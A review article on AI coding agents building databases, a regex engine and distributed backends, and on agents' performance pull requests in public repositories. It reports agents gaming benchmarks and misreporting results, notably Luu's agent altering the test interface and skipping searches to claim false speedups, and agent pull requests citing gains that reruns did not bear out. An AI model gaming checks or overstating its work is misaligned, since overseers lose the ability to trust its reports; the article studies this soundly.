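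SpecDB supports only the features that TPC-C uses, and Lou and colleagues do not guarantee correct answers to other queries. This is deliberate, because they want a separate database for each workload. They calculate that SpecDB needs 183 lines of code per unit of throughput and PostgreSQL 6,358, but the simulated users fix the throughput, so the ratio shows only that SpecDB has less code.

### A regex engine built in a month-long loop

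SpecDB's agent tuned the database on the same benchmark later used to evaluate it. *The benchmarkpocalypse* (Luu, 2026) shows how misleading such a result can be. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about performance, had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol build FRE, a regex engine, which searches text for patterns such as words ending in "ing". The agent worked in a loop for a month with little supervision, though Luu told it not to tune the engine too closely to the benchmark.

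The agent's goal was to beat the regex crate, the standard regex library for Rust, on rebar, a large collection of regex benchmarks. Luu calls the crate the fastest general-purpose regex engine in existence. FRE roughly matched it after a couple of weeks, and a couple of weeks later the agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast as the crate.

Luu then tried FRE on a holdout benchmark, a set of tests that the agent had not used while tuning the code. These tests came from ripgrep, a file-search program. FRE was about 10 times slower than the Rust library on the tests that finished. On others, its running time grew so quickly that Luu gave up waiting.

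This is overfitting to a benchmark, which means making code faster on the benchmark's tests without making it similarly faster on other work. An agent in a loop can do this without intending to deceive. It tries a change, runs the benchmark and keeps the change if the score improves. Some changes make the engine better at searching text in general, while others help only with patterns or texts like those in the tests. Both kinds raise the score, so the agent keeps both, and over a month the narrower changes accumulate.

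The agent still found ways to improve its score on Rebar that did not carry over to ripgrep's tests, even though Rebar is fairly comprehensive.

Luu then told the agent that the engine would be judged on a holdout benchmark. After the agent worked on it further, FRE went from 10 times slower than the Rust library on the holdout to 2.4 times slower. Some of the holdout tests made little sense to Luu. On those that seemed to matter, FRE was 4 times slower.

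Luu had seen the same approach work better than simply telling an agent not to cheat. This makes sense, because an agent that cannot see the final tests can do well on them only by writing code that works in general. But Luu did not run a second agent for the same time without mentioning a holdout, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work. Luu is also unsure whether the approach would work as well on other projects.

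### Errors in the original measurement

Just before publishing, Luu spent a minute or two checking the agent's results and found that even the original 1.4 was wrong. Luu had told the agent to run the tests the way rebar does, but the agent had changed the interface between the tests and the engine, which let FRE use optimizations that rebar does not allow. With the tests run properly, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library, though about twice as fast as RE2, another widely used engine.

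The agent went back to work, and the same thing happened again:

| Stage | Agent's result on rebar | Result after Luu's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | 1.4 times faster than the Rust library | 1.5 times slower |
| After a few more hours | 1.28 times faster | 1.4 times slower |
| After another night | 1.5 times faster | Not checked |

One of the new tricks was for a test that counts matches of the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$` in a text. That pattern matches the whole text, so FRE returned the count without reading any of it. In another test, an engine is supposed to search a file line by line, but FRE searched many lines at once.

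These tricks are a different problem from overfitting. An overfitted engine does run the tests quickly, and testing it on a holdout shows that it is slower elsewhere. With a changed interface or a skipped search, the benchmark does not time the intended task, and someone has to read the code or the test setup to notice. Agents in GSO and SWE-fficiency also exploited their tests, but the maintainers of those benchmarks looked for tricks, whereas Luu's agent ran its own benchmark.

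The correction makes the overfitting look less severe. FRE had appeared to be 1.4 times faster on rebar and 2.4 times slower on the holdout, a more than threefold difference between the two sets of tests. Measured properly, it was 1.5 times slower on rebar, which reduces the difference to a factor of 1.6. General slowness and overfitting therefore contributed about equally to the 2.4-fold gap on the holdout (1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4).

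Luu stresses that all these numbers are rough. Luu wrote the post in about half an hour as an experiment in publishing quickly, and expected further checking to reveal more errors in the benchmarks. The agent kept changing the code, so the charts do not always match the text. The overall figures are averages that weight every test equally, although nobody knows how often people use each kind of search. The tests ran on an ARM server processor for which FRE had special optimizations, so the results may overstate its performance. Luu also left out strict safeguards on purpose, to see what would happen without them. On another project, an AI for the board game Azul, avoiding overfitting did not take a disproportionate effort.

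The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how fast a regex engine GPT-5.6 Sol could build with good supervision, but much stronger evidence that an agent's reports of speedups need checking. The first two times the agent claimed to have beaten the Rust library, a few minutes of inspection by someone who says they know almost nothing about regex performance showed that its engine was slower.

Programmers gamed benchmarks long before they had agents. Luu recalls that Sun once found a compiler optimization that made one program in SPECfp2000, a collection of processor benchmarks, run 12 times faster. Finding such tricks used to take skilled engineers a lot of time. Now someone can type for a few minutes, leave an agent to run, and get a similar result, often without wanting or noticing the tricks. Luu reports seeing a claimed speedup of this kind at least once a week.

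### Cheap code for special purposes

FRE beats the Rust library at some tasks, and Luu does not conclude that agents are useless for systems programming. There is still no reason to use FRE as a general library, since a faster and better-tested one exists. The agent also wrote a version that translates a pattern into machine code before searching. The translation can take several seconds, far too long for a quick search. If the same pattern is used many times and the translation time doesn't count, this version is faster than the Rust library even on the holdout tests. A search tool could start with the ordinary version and switch to the machine code when it is ready.

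Few teams would have considered this before. When Luu worked on Bing's search index, its code contained several compilers, each written for one place where speed mattered. A very senior engineer had built them, someone with rare expertise and the freedom to spend time on such specialized code. Luu estimates that running a model in a loop has cut the cost of this kind of work by many orders of magnitude, and thinks custom databases could plausibly follow within some number of years.

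SpecDB is an early attempt at one. Lou and colleagues also describe Bespoke OLAP, a system that generates an engine for a fixed set of analytical queries. Its developers report that the generated engines ran two standard sets of queries about 10 and 12 times faster than DuckDB, a general-purpose database. The engines are this fast partly because they leave out most of what a database normally does, including concurrency control and crash recovery, and they pass any unexpected query to an ordinary database.

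Specialization also changes what counts as overfitting. If a company's workload consists of a few fixed queries, code that is fast only on those queries meets its needs. The risk is that the benchmark differs from the workload, or that the workload changes. The holdout should then consist of real queries and data, withheld from the agent during tuning, from the same system, and should include more data than the company has today.

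Generating specialized code still takes some human work. Each new workload for SpecDB needs a new run that takes hours of computing, and the user has to supply a realistic test and a target. The agent can also misdiagnose a problem and get stuck. While tuning the stock check, it made three attempts in a row without progress, which triggered a rule that it return the problem to the user.

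## Experiments in designing distributed backends

A backend that outgrows one machine needs a plan for dividing its data and work among many. Red Planet Labs' *Teaching LLMs to one-shot complex backends at scale, report #1* is the first of three progress reports from 2026 on whether Claude models can make such plans. One-shotting a backend means building it from a written task without further human help. On the harder tasks, the agents at first wrote backends that worked but would have wasted memory or gained little from extra machines. After the company revised its instructions many times, the agents produced designs that passed its tests.

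### Rama and the company that sells it

The agents build on Rama, the company's own platform, which stores an application's data and runs its code on the same cluster of machines. Red Planet Labs' *How we reduced the cost of building Twitter at Twitter-scale by 100x* (2023) explains that incoming events go into logs, programs called topologies process them, and the results go into indexed stores called PStates. Rama splits each store into partitions across the cluster, but the programmer decides which partition holds which data.

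Red Planet Labs earns money when people use Rama. The platform is free for clusters of up to two machines. Larger clusters of up to 100 machines cost $1,000 a month plus $100 per machine, according to the company's *Our Pricing*. The company also builds backends for clients, which it says it can do "with huge profit margins" (*Rama, the 100x developer platform, is now free for production use*, 2025).

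Red Planet Labs argues that agents do better on Rama because a conventional backend joins separate databases, queues and caches, and most mistakes occur where these connect. As evidence that agents struggle with conventional backends, it cites *Constraint decay*, but that study used different tasks, different instructions and mostly different models. Red Planet Labs didn't give the same agents the same tasks and equally careful instructions on a conventional backend, such as PostgreSQL with a message queue, so its experiments can't show how much Rama helps. Rama may even have been a handicap in one respect, since models have probably seen little code written for it.

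### What the hidden tests check

Each task comes with a description of the required operations, latency targets and other constraints. Before the agent starts, the company encrypts its own solution and tests. The agent writes the backend and tests for it. Once those tests pass, the agent succeeds if the backend also passes the company's hidden tests.

Besides checking replies, the hidden tests force failures and retries, check that work is balanced across the cluster, and count the operations in RocksDB, the storage engine underneath Rama. Counting operations, like counting database queries, exposes wasteful code even with little data. Some tests also check which kind of topology the agent chose, so passing depends partly on agreeing with the company's idea of good design.

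The three reports, however, give no throughput or latency measurements from a cluster running agent-written code. They also describe success in words such as "consistently" and "almost every run", without saying how many runs there were. A team would treat a method that fails one time in three very differently from one that fails one time in fifty. *ServerBench*, the test in which agents design servers for language models, gives full counts. Agents produced 22 systems that passed verification in 33 runs, and 13 of the 33 runs beat the strongest existing system in the comparison.

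By the time of the first report, agents using Claude Opus 4.6 reliably solved three tasks. One was a bank-transfer service that must never lose or repeat a payment, even if a machine fails halfway through.

Another backend stored page-loading times and had to summarize any period from a minute to many years. Summarizing five years from per-minute totals would take about 2.6 million reads. Also keeping totals for each hour, day and 30-day block reduces this to fewer than 300. The agent itself worked out how many levels of totals to keep, using the company's instructions, which gave approximate costs for each type of disk operation.

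The third task was an auction service that had to notify each seller and bidder exactly once. In some runs the agent found a design the company had not considered. The design gave every notification a fixed key made from the listing and the type of notification, so a retry after a failure overwrote the old notification instead of adding a second one.

### Phased planning and validation

At first the instructions were little more than Rama's documentation. The agent read them at the start of a session and then made mistakes that they warned against. The company reorganized the work into eight phases:

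1. List the requirements that the task implies but does not state.
2. Plan the data structures and the processing.
3. Check the plan against situations such as simultaneous requests and retries.
4. Write the code, following the plan.
5. Check the code against a list of common mistakes.
6. Write tests for every operation and edge case.
7. Check the tests.
8. Run them.

In every phase except the last, the agent has to write something to a file, such as a plan or a completed checklist, so that it cannot skip a phase unnoticed.

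The agent originally went through all eight phases in one session. On harder tasks, it settled on a design early and kept to it even when it later found problems, which it explained away in the checking phases. The company then wrote a script that starts a new session for each phase. In each new session, the agent sees the task and the files from earlier phases, but not the conversation that led to them. In the checking phases, it is told to look for faults.

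Research on fresh sessions gives this explanation only modest support. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a model finds errors better in a new session than in the one that produced the work. A later re-analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), used the same 30 pieces of work, with 150 known errors. It measured reviews by F1, which falls if a reviewer misses errors or reports false ones. Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Red Planet Labs changed the sessions, the checklists and the wording of its instructions over the same months, and the checklists may have helped more than the new sessions.

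The wording of instructions also mattered. Agents often ignored a plain recommendation but followed a prohibition if it came with a reason. They also skipped failure handling, reasoning that the code was only for local testing, so the company now tells them, falsely, that the backend will go into production.

### Fan-out to millions of followers

The fourth task was fan-out for a social network, where each new post has to reach the timelines of all the author's followers. Red Planet Labs had already built such a system by hand in its 2023 copy of the social network Mastodon, which took nine person-months. It had 100 million simulated users who wrote 3,500 posts a second. Each post went to 403 followers on average, which meant about 1.4 million timeline entries a second.

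Keeping the timelines in memory instead of writing all those entries to disk raised throughput 15-fold. The task therefore required agents to keep timelines in memory and, after a crash, to rebuild any lost timeline from recent posts by the people its user follows.

Opus 4.6 got the functions right and designed the rebuilding, but it failed on memory use and fairness.

The human design stores only the author's ID and the post's ID for each of the latest 600 posts in a timeline. At eight bytes per ID, a timeline takes 9.6 kB, or just under 5 TB for 500 million users. The agent also stored the text of every post, in a tree of separate objects. If a post averages 300 bytes, the text alone takes 180 kB per timeline and 90 TB in total, not counting the tree's overhead. This extra storage was unnecessary because the backend can look up the text when someone opens the timeline.

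The fairness failure occurred because the agent's code delivered each post to all followers at once. A post to 20 million followers would add as many writes as the whole network usually makes in about 14 seconds, delaying other people's posts. The human design delivers each post to at most 64,000 followers per round. A post to 20 million followers then takes about three minutes to reach them all, while a post by someone with 100 followers still arrives in the next round.

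According to Red Planet Labs' *Teaching LLMs to one-shot complex backends at scale, report #2*, agents using Claude Fable, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 later solved the task consistently. Opus 4.6 had also been tested earlier, so the improvement did not depend on a newer model.

The company's most important change was probably to require a memory estimate in the plan. For everything the backend stores, the agent estimates the bytes per entry, the number of entries and the total memory, and considers whether it could fetch some of the data on request instead. A second agent repeats the analysis and rejects a wasteful plan. Some agents had chosen the compact format while planning and then written the code with a "simpler" one, so code now fails its check if it departs from the plan, unless the plan was wrong or much slower.

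This guidance closely follows the agents' earlier failures, although, as Red Planet Labs stresses, it never mentions fan-out or timelines. The agents had used a data structure called TreeMap, which the new checklist gives as an example of what to avoid. They had stored text that they could have fetched later, and reviewers using the checklist must fail any plan that does this. The company also documented the technique that agents then used to spread a delivery over several rounds.

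The company also changed the task description, which now says that most users have fewer than 100 followers while some have millions. It credits this sentence with getting agents to address fairness. Two other additions relaxed the requirements. Agents could assume that nobody posts more than once every five seconds, and a rebuilt timeline could include posts from before the user followed their author. Before the second addition, agents had built complex mechanisms to record when each person followed whom, to meet a requirement that nobody had intended.

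### Dividing the social graph among partitions

For the fan-out task, the company supplied the module that records who follows whom. The next task was to build that module. The backend has to read a user's list of followers whenever that user posts, and deciding where to store the lists is difficult because some are a million times longer than others.

The simplest design stores each user's list of followers on one partition. This works for a user with 100 followers but overloads the partition when a celebrity posts. If reading one entry takes 3 microseconds, reading a list of 100 million takes 300 seconds on a single partition. If the list is split evenly over 128 partitions, each takes 2.3 seconds to read its share.

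Spreading everyone's followers over all N partitions fixes the imbalance but creates a worse problem. The backend now has to look on every partition to find even 100 followers, and each lookup begins with a seek, a random disk read. Red Planet Labs' *Teaching LLMs to one-shot complex backends at scale, report #3* puts a seek at about 0.5 ms, so a backend with one partition can do 2,000 seeks a second and read at most 2,000 short lists. With 128 partitions, it can do 256,000 seeks a second, but each list needs 128 of them, so the extra machines don't raise the limit.

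Agents kept proposing this design. They also often chose a single threshold. For example, a user's list stays on one partition up to 1,000 followers and is spread across all partitions above that. This works if nearly everyone is below the threshold but fails if many users have about 5,000 followers, because their lists are spread across every partition when five would be enough.

The sound design adds roughly one partition for every 1,000 followers, up to the size of the cluster. The table shows how many seeks it takes to read the list of a user with 5,000 followers, and the total disk time.

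| Where the followers go | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one partition | 1 (0.5 ms) | 1 (0.5 ms) | 1 (0.5 ms) |
| Across all partitions | 1 (0.5 ms) | 16 (8 ms) | 128 (64 ms) |
| Across all partitions above 1,000 followers | 1 (0.5 ms) | 16 (8 ms) | 128 (64 ms) |
| One partition per 1,000 followers | 1 (0.5 ms) | 5 (2.5 ms) | 5 (2.5 ms) |

The partitions can read in parallel, so a user would not necessarily wait 64 ms. But every read still uses 64 ms of disk time in total, which is then unavailable for other requests.

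### The seek-count rule

Agents stopped making these mistakes when the company required them to calculate how many seeks their designs would need. Each plan must now include a table of the total seeks per operation across the cluster, for 1, 16 and 128 partitions. The agent weights each kind of user by how often operations involve them. If the weighted number of seeks grows substantially between 1 and 128 partitions, the agent has to redesign.

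Seeks have to be added up over the whole cluster. Dividing them by the number of partitions would make the design that spreads everything look perfect, because it would score one seek per partition at any size.

The weights matter just as much. Suppose 99% of reads concern users with 100 followers and 1% concern users with 5,000. At 128 partitions, the single threshold averages 2.3 seeks per read and the sound design averages 1.04, a difference that an agent might reasonably accept. If half the reads concern users with 5,000 followers, the averages are 64.5 and 3. An agent can use the calculation to reject the single threshold only if it knows, or correctly guesses, how many followers users have.

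The rule also cannot detect an overloaded partition. Keeping every list on one partition requires a single seek at any cluster size, so the simplest design is the best by this measure. The balance requirement has to exclude it.

Seeks also account for only part of the read time. At 3 microseconds an entry, reading 5,000 followers takes 15 ms in any of these designs, compared with 2.5 ms for seeks in the sound one. When both are counted, the single threshold at 128 partitions uses about 4.5 times as much total read time as the sound design, rather than 26 times. For users with 100 followers, reading the entries takes only 0.3 ms, so seeks are a good guide to the read time added by spreading short lists too widely.

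The method would work outside Rama, because any database split across machines has the same problem. A team could require an agent to count the partitions that each common query touches, at today's cluster size and at ten times that size, before it writes any code.

### Decomposition, run times and differences between models

When the company combined the social graph and fan-out in one task, agents that had solved each part separately went back to spreading every user's followers across all partitions. The company added a step in which an agent divides the task into stages, each with one hard problem. Every stage then goes through the full set of phases.

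In the first version of this step, the agent wrote a short specification for each stage. These often contained design decisions or extra restrictions, which agents in later phases treated as fixed. Now the agent only lists which operations belong to each stage, and every stage works from the original task. The company had fixed a similar problem in the first of the eight phases, where agents had written design choices into the list of requirements, which exempted those choices from checking.

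The social-graph task takes 60 to 90 minutes. A chat service with rooms, threads and unread counts takes 4.5 to 8 hours or somewhat more, and agents divide the work into six or seven stages. The company's engineers spent months on their Mastodon copy, though that system did far more than any of these tasks require.

The choice of model mattered most for planning. In the third report, which gives no version numbers, the company used Opus at low effort to write the code and varied the planner:

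| Planner, at high effort | Social graph and fan-out together | Chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | Passes consistently | Passes in about 4.5 hours |
| Opus | Usually gets one thing wrong | Finds the right solution, in more than 8 hours |

When Opus was the planner, much of the extra time on the chat service went into finding and correcting mistakes in the original design. In a few runs where Sonnet wrote the code, it made significantly more mistakes than Opus or Fable. A team with a limited budget might therefore do best to use its strongest model for the plan and a cheaper one for the code, as long as the cheaper one is good enough to follow the plan. All the published results are for Anthropic's models. Red Planet Labs planned to test others next but had published no fourth report by early December 2026.

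### Are these production-grade systems?

The third report disputes the common view that models can build prototypes but not, on their own, production-grade systems with tight performance constraints. The first report says that "humans remain vastly better" at broad systems design with many tradeoffs. It describes the aim as a workflow in which people help with the main design decisions and agents handle the rest.

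The two positions are compatible if the company's claim covers only well-specified parts of a system. In these tasks, people had already decided what to build, which operations it needed, how fast they had to be and which guarantees were unnecessary. Within those limits, the agents made real design decisions, and their abilities grew quickly. In the first report, the company thought models might never find the right memory format for timelines by themselves, but by the second they were finding it.

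People also put a great deal of work into the instructions. They read transcripts of the agents' reasoning, worked out why each design went wrong, revised the guidance and reran the task until the agent passed consistently. Models could search the transcripts but were poor at explaining their own mistakes, and when the company asked them for better instructions, the ones they proposed included hints about the particular task.

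This method of development makes it hard to tell how well the instructions would work on a new problem. The people who revised the guidance could see the tests, although the agents could not, and the company itself asks how many tasks it would need to rule out overfitting. The models may also have been trained on the company's solutions, since it published the fan-out design and the Mastodon code in 2023, but the early failures suggest that the models had not simply memorized them.

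The agents' results on each new task, before the company adapted its instructions, are the closest thing to a holdout test. The agents failed at fan-out, at the social graph and at the two combined, each time with instructions that had worked on the previous tasks. A team that adopts the workflow for a different kind of backend should expect similar failures at first, and will need someone who can recognize them. A better test would be to freeze the instructions, have outsiders write several new tasks and report every run.

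The company eventually wants the agent to build a complete server for Matrix, an open standard for chat between independently run servers. The agent would have to pass Matrix's reference tests and also write and run benchmarks that demonstrate scaling. InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* (2026) describes an earlier Matrix server that the internet company Cloudflare released with the exaggerated label "production-grade". Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, found that it did not check permissions or implement the features that let servers share rooms safely. The login code still contained a reminder to add the authorization check. Programmers who read the code suspected that a model had written much of it. Cloudflare's *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver* now calls the server a proof of concept.

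The Rama agents face much stricter tests than that server did, but production also involves failures that no test anticipated. None of the Rama tasks requires an agent to find out why a running cluster has failed. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current agents could diagnose 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, and found "substantial gaps" in their ability to do so. A recurring problem was tunnel vision, much like the early commitment to one design that Red Planet Labs saw.

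## Performance changes by agents in public repositories

Benchmarks such as GSO and SWE-fficiency time every patch an agent writes. In real GitHub projects, maintainers decide whether to merge an agent's proposed speedup, often with no visible check that the code became faster. *Merged, Not Measured*, from September 2026, examined 1,262 such proposals and reran 53 of them.

### From 71,677 pull requests to 1,262 fixes

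The researchers began with AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. They took the 71,677 that six agents had opened by October 24, 2025, in repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. They narrowed these down in three steps:

| Step | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Search the text for phrases typical of performance fixes, such as "takes too long" or "N+1 query" | 7,660 |
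| Have two language models classify each one, with a third to settle disagreements | 1,613 |
| Have two researchers classify each one, with a third to settle disagreements | 1,262 |

A pull request counted only if its main change was meant to reduce the product's own use of time, memory or input/output. This excluded pull requests that sped up test pipelines, and those that added features and merely mentioned speed in their descriptions. The researchers estimate that the text search missed about a tenth of the performance fixes.

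The 1,262 fixes came from 582 repositories. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex wrote almost three quarters of them, and Claude Code wrote only 60. All the agents used models at least a year older than those of late 2026. The most common problem was repeated computation (27%), and the most common remedy was a cache, which stores a result for reuse.

Of the 1,105 fixes that were no longer open, 57% had been merged. Half of the merges came within 1.2 hours. Of the rejections, 61% had no stated reason, and only 3% included a request for a measurement.

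Maintainers who merge quickly can let through fixes that do nothing. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio player for web pages, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it, without a comment. The fix was supposed to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that the player would not recompute it when the user zoomed. But the new code checked a field that it never set, so the player still recomputed the data each time it drew decoded audio.

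### Rerunning the rejected fixes

To check the agents' claims, the researchers sampled 30 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement. Seven could not be run because they needed a live database or a very large build. For the other 23, an agent based on Claude Opus built the versions from before and after the change and ran the same workload three times on each. The agent did not know whether maintainers had merged the fix.

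A claim held if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain, so a fix claimed to double the speed had to make the code at least 1.5 times as fast. Six of the 23 claims held, four held partly and 13 failed. The median speedup was 1.02 times.

Six of the 13 failed changes made the code slower. One changed how the query engine Opteryx applies a row limit and made a query on 1,000 rows take 80 times as long. Another added a cache to an extension for the 3D program Blender and made a benchmark 57 times slower. That pull request included a profile, but the profile measured the same version of the code as both "before" and "after". Of the other seven, five made no difference beyond noise, one crashed, and one did not contain the change it described.

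Some of the improvements were large. One fix cut a project-planning chart's redraws by a factor of 37, and another reduced memory allocations from 218 to 27 per operation.

The researchers call this part of the study a pilot. Three runs are too few to detect a gain of a few percent, though noise is unlikely to explain an 80-fold slowdown. The workloads are a bigger concern. The agent had to make up its own for 16 of the 23 fixes, so a change that helps only at production scale could have looked useless. Even if the workloads were fair, the sample is so small that the true share of claims that hold could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 46%. Because the sample contains only rejected fixes, it does not show how often agents' claims are true in general.

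### Rerunning the merged fixes

The researchers tested 30 merged fixes more carefully. They ran each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes, starting with the size used in the pull request's own test. They counted a fix as successful only if it reduced median resource use by at least 5% at the largest size and the reduction was statistically significant. If the pull request claimed a specific gain, the measured gain also had to be statistically compatible with that claim.

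| Sample | Fixes rerun | Held or delivered | Improved, but less than claimed | No significant gain, slower or otherwise failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 23 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| Merged | 30 | 18 | 3 | 9 |

The two rows are not comparable, so they are not evidence that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. The merged fixes had to change a test and run without a network, database or graphics processor. Only ten of them claimed a specific gain, while most of the rejected ones did, so the merged fixes often had an easier target. Of those ten, four reached their target, three improved by less and three showed no gain or a loss.

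Results also depended on workload size. Eight of the 30 merged fixes were slower than the original code at one of the three sizes. One fix, in the library java-util, replaced a scan through a map's keys with a binary search. The new code was 9% slower with four keys, the number used in the pull request's own test, but 4.8 times faster with 600. A team that timed only the small case would have rejected a useful change.

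That binary search also missed a key if the keys were added in descending order. The researchers found such problems by generating tests for the changed lines and running them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way that the description did not mention. In 10 of these, it failed or returned a different result on input that the function was meant to handle.

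One of the 14 fixes changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. The new version let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. A test with a few clients would never reveal this fault, because it appears only when the service is busy.

### What the agents' tests check

Agents changed a test file in 37% of their fixes, but only 11% of fixes included a performance test or benchmark. About a third of those used a toy workload.

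Even a performance test may be too lenient to catch a serious slowdown. In the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allows a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code did this in about 41 microseconds, so the test would fail only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower.

A better example comes from the scheduling service Cal.com, where the agent Devin reported cutting the time to compute available slots from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Its test creates up to 2,000 date ranges and allows two seconds. The test would catch a return to the old code, but not a slowdown from 70 milliseconds to one second.

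A test protects a speedup only if it fails on the old, slow code. The researchers reran 30 merged fixes. The pull request's own tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and they passed in 17 of those. They failed because of performance in only two.

### Why history predicted merging better than content

Maintainers merged 55% of the fixes that changed tests and 58% of the rest. Rejected fixes were, if anything, slightly more likely than merged ones to include a measurement. The kind of inefficiency made no clear difference to whether a fix was merged. The number of the same agent's pull requests already merged into the repository mattered much more.

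| The agent's history in the repository | Share of performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| No earlier pull requests | 37% |
| Earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

The repository's overall record with agents was an even stronger predictor of whether a performance fix was merged. Maintainers who had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, while those who had merged over 90% merged 84%.

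Much of this probably reflects who is allowed to merge. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from their user's account, and 81% to 95% of their merged fixes were merged by that user. A developer who uses Codex every day and merges whatever it produces builds up a long record of merges and will probably merge the next fix too. In that case, the record reflects the developer's habits rather than trust the agent earned by writing good code.

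Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules use bot accounts, so a person has to merge their work. Some projects rarely merge it, whatever the pull request contains. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that added duplicate text to prompts. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

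Human authors also have a higher merge rate because many can merge their own work. In five repositories with many pull requests of all kinds from both humans and agents, 80% of the humans' pull requests were merged, compared with 41% of the agents'. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 35% for humans and 39% for agents. Devin wrote almost all of the agents' pull requests in these repositories.

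The content of a fix was related to whether it was merged. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in a typical merged fix and 15% in a rejected one, and the difference also appeared within individual repositories. Reviewers may find it easier to approve a fix that replaces slow code than one that adds a cache and several helper functions. The researchers also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, from the same repository and agent. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs without seeing the outcomes. It may have seen some of these pull requests in training, but the result suggests that a careful reader notices differences that the researchers' categories did not capture.

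These are all correlations, and nobody has tested whether rewriting a fix affects its chance of being merged. Still, the share of an agent's fixes that get merged is a poor measure of how well it optimizes code.

### How agents and humans support their claims

A pilot study of pull requests up to August 2025 suggested that human developers document their speedups better than agents do. It found some form of validation in 45.7% of 324 agent performance pull requests and 63.6% of 83 human ones. The same group's follow-up, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison with 1,130 agent and 1,130 human pull requests up to June 2026 and found almost no difference.

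| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Some validation stated | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those with validation: mainly a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those with validation: mainly reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of those with validation: at least one performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Agents improved over time, but that explains only part of the change from the pilot. In the first half of the larger study's period, which includes the pilot's period, the rates were already 69.5% for agents and 74.1% for humans. The two studies also selected and labeled pull requests differently. The pilot took human pull requests only from repositories with at least 500 stars but accepted agent pull requests from repositories with as few as 100 stars, while the larger study used the same repositories for both.

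The trend in benchmark use is clearer. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' validated pull requests and 49.4% of the humans'. A year later, the shares were 60.1% and 58.7%.

These figures are much higher than the 11% in *Merged, Not Measured* because they count timings reported anywhere in a pull request. The 11% counts only fixes that include a performance test or benchmark as code, which others can rerun.

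A pull request also counted as validated if it only argued that the new code does less work, and about half of the validated pull requests from each group contained no performance figure. People and agents were equally likely to leave out a change's drawbacks. Of 96 caching and buffering changes that reported a gain in speed or input/output, only 17 also reported using more memory. The researchers did not rerun anything, so they could not tell a sound benchmark from one like the Blender profile, which compared a version with itself.

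An earlier study, *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2025), sorted 1,221 performance pull requests by agents into 52 topics and ten broader categories, from compilers to user interfaces. Maintainers rejected 36.5% of these, compared with 22.7% of agents' other pull requests. They rejected changes to user interfaces, AI features and analytics most often, and merged low-level changes such as compiler improvements most quickly.

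That ranking may reflect differences between the agents more than differences between the optimizations. Codex wrote over 90% of the low-level changes, and the people who run Codex usually merge its work themselves. *Merged, Not Measured* classified fixes by hand and found that the type of fix made little difference to acceptance. The one exception was postponing work until the program needs it, which maintainers accepted only 40% of the time. In one such case, an agent made a program load faster by delaying some imports until a later command. The maintainer rejected the change because every session runs that command anyway.

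### Slow code introduced by other changes

All of these pull requests were meant to make software faster, but slow code is more likely to come from new features and bug fixes, where speed isn't the main concern.

Human programmers often introduce slow code. In 2017, Chen and Shang found that 19.6% of the commits they studied in Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, made something significantly slower. In RxJava, a library for handling streams of events, the figure was 67.4%. *Merged, Not Measured* cites these results but gives no comparable figures for agents, so examples of agents writing slow code do not show that agents are worse than people.

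The most extreme example comes from Codeflash, which sells code optimization tools. It reported that 118 functions in two pull requests written with Claude Code, totaling 76,000 lines, ran between 3 and 446 times slower than optimized versions. Codeflash benefits from such findings, and two pull requests cannot show how common the problem is. The comparison also doesn't show whether a typical programmer would have written faster code. Even a 446-fold slowdown may not matter if the function rarely runs.

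In a much broader study, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google examined 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026 at a large technology company, which they do not name. The company's editing tools recorded whether AI or a person wrote the code, so the researchers did not have to guess. They could also see how much processor time and memory individual functions used in production.

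Over the year, processor use by mostly AI-written functions grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written ones. Memory use grew to almost 1.36 times, compared with 1.25. Relative to where each group began, the AI-written functions therefore ended about 5% higher on processor use and 8% higher on memory. These figures are adjusted for the applications' overall growth. The differences are far smaller than one might expect from Codeflash's numbers, but a few percent is expensive for a company with large data centers.

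Differences in the code may help explain the cause. AI-written C++ contained about twice as many loops as human-written code and called standard library functions much less often. It also drew 39% more warnings about unnecessary copying and memory allocation, such as copying a large object when the program could pass the original. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which classified problems from repository histories, developers' conversations with AI and interviews, likewise found that most performance problems involved unnecessary computation or data.

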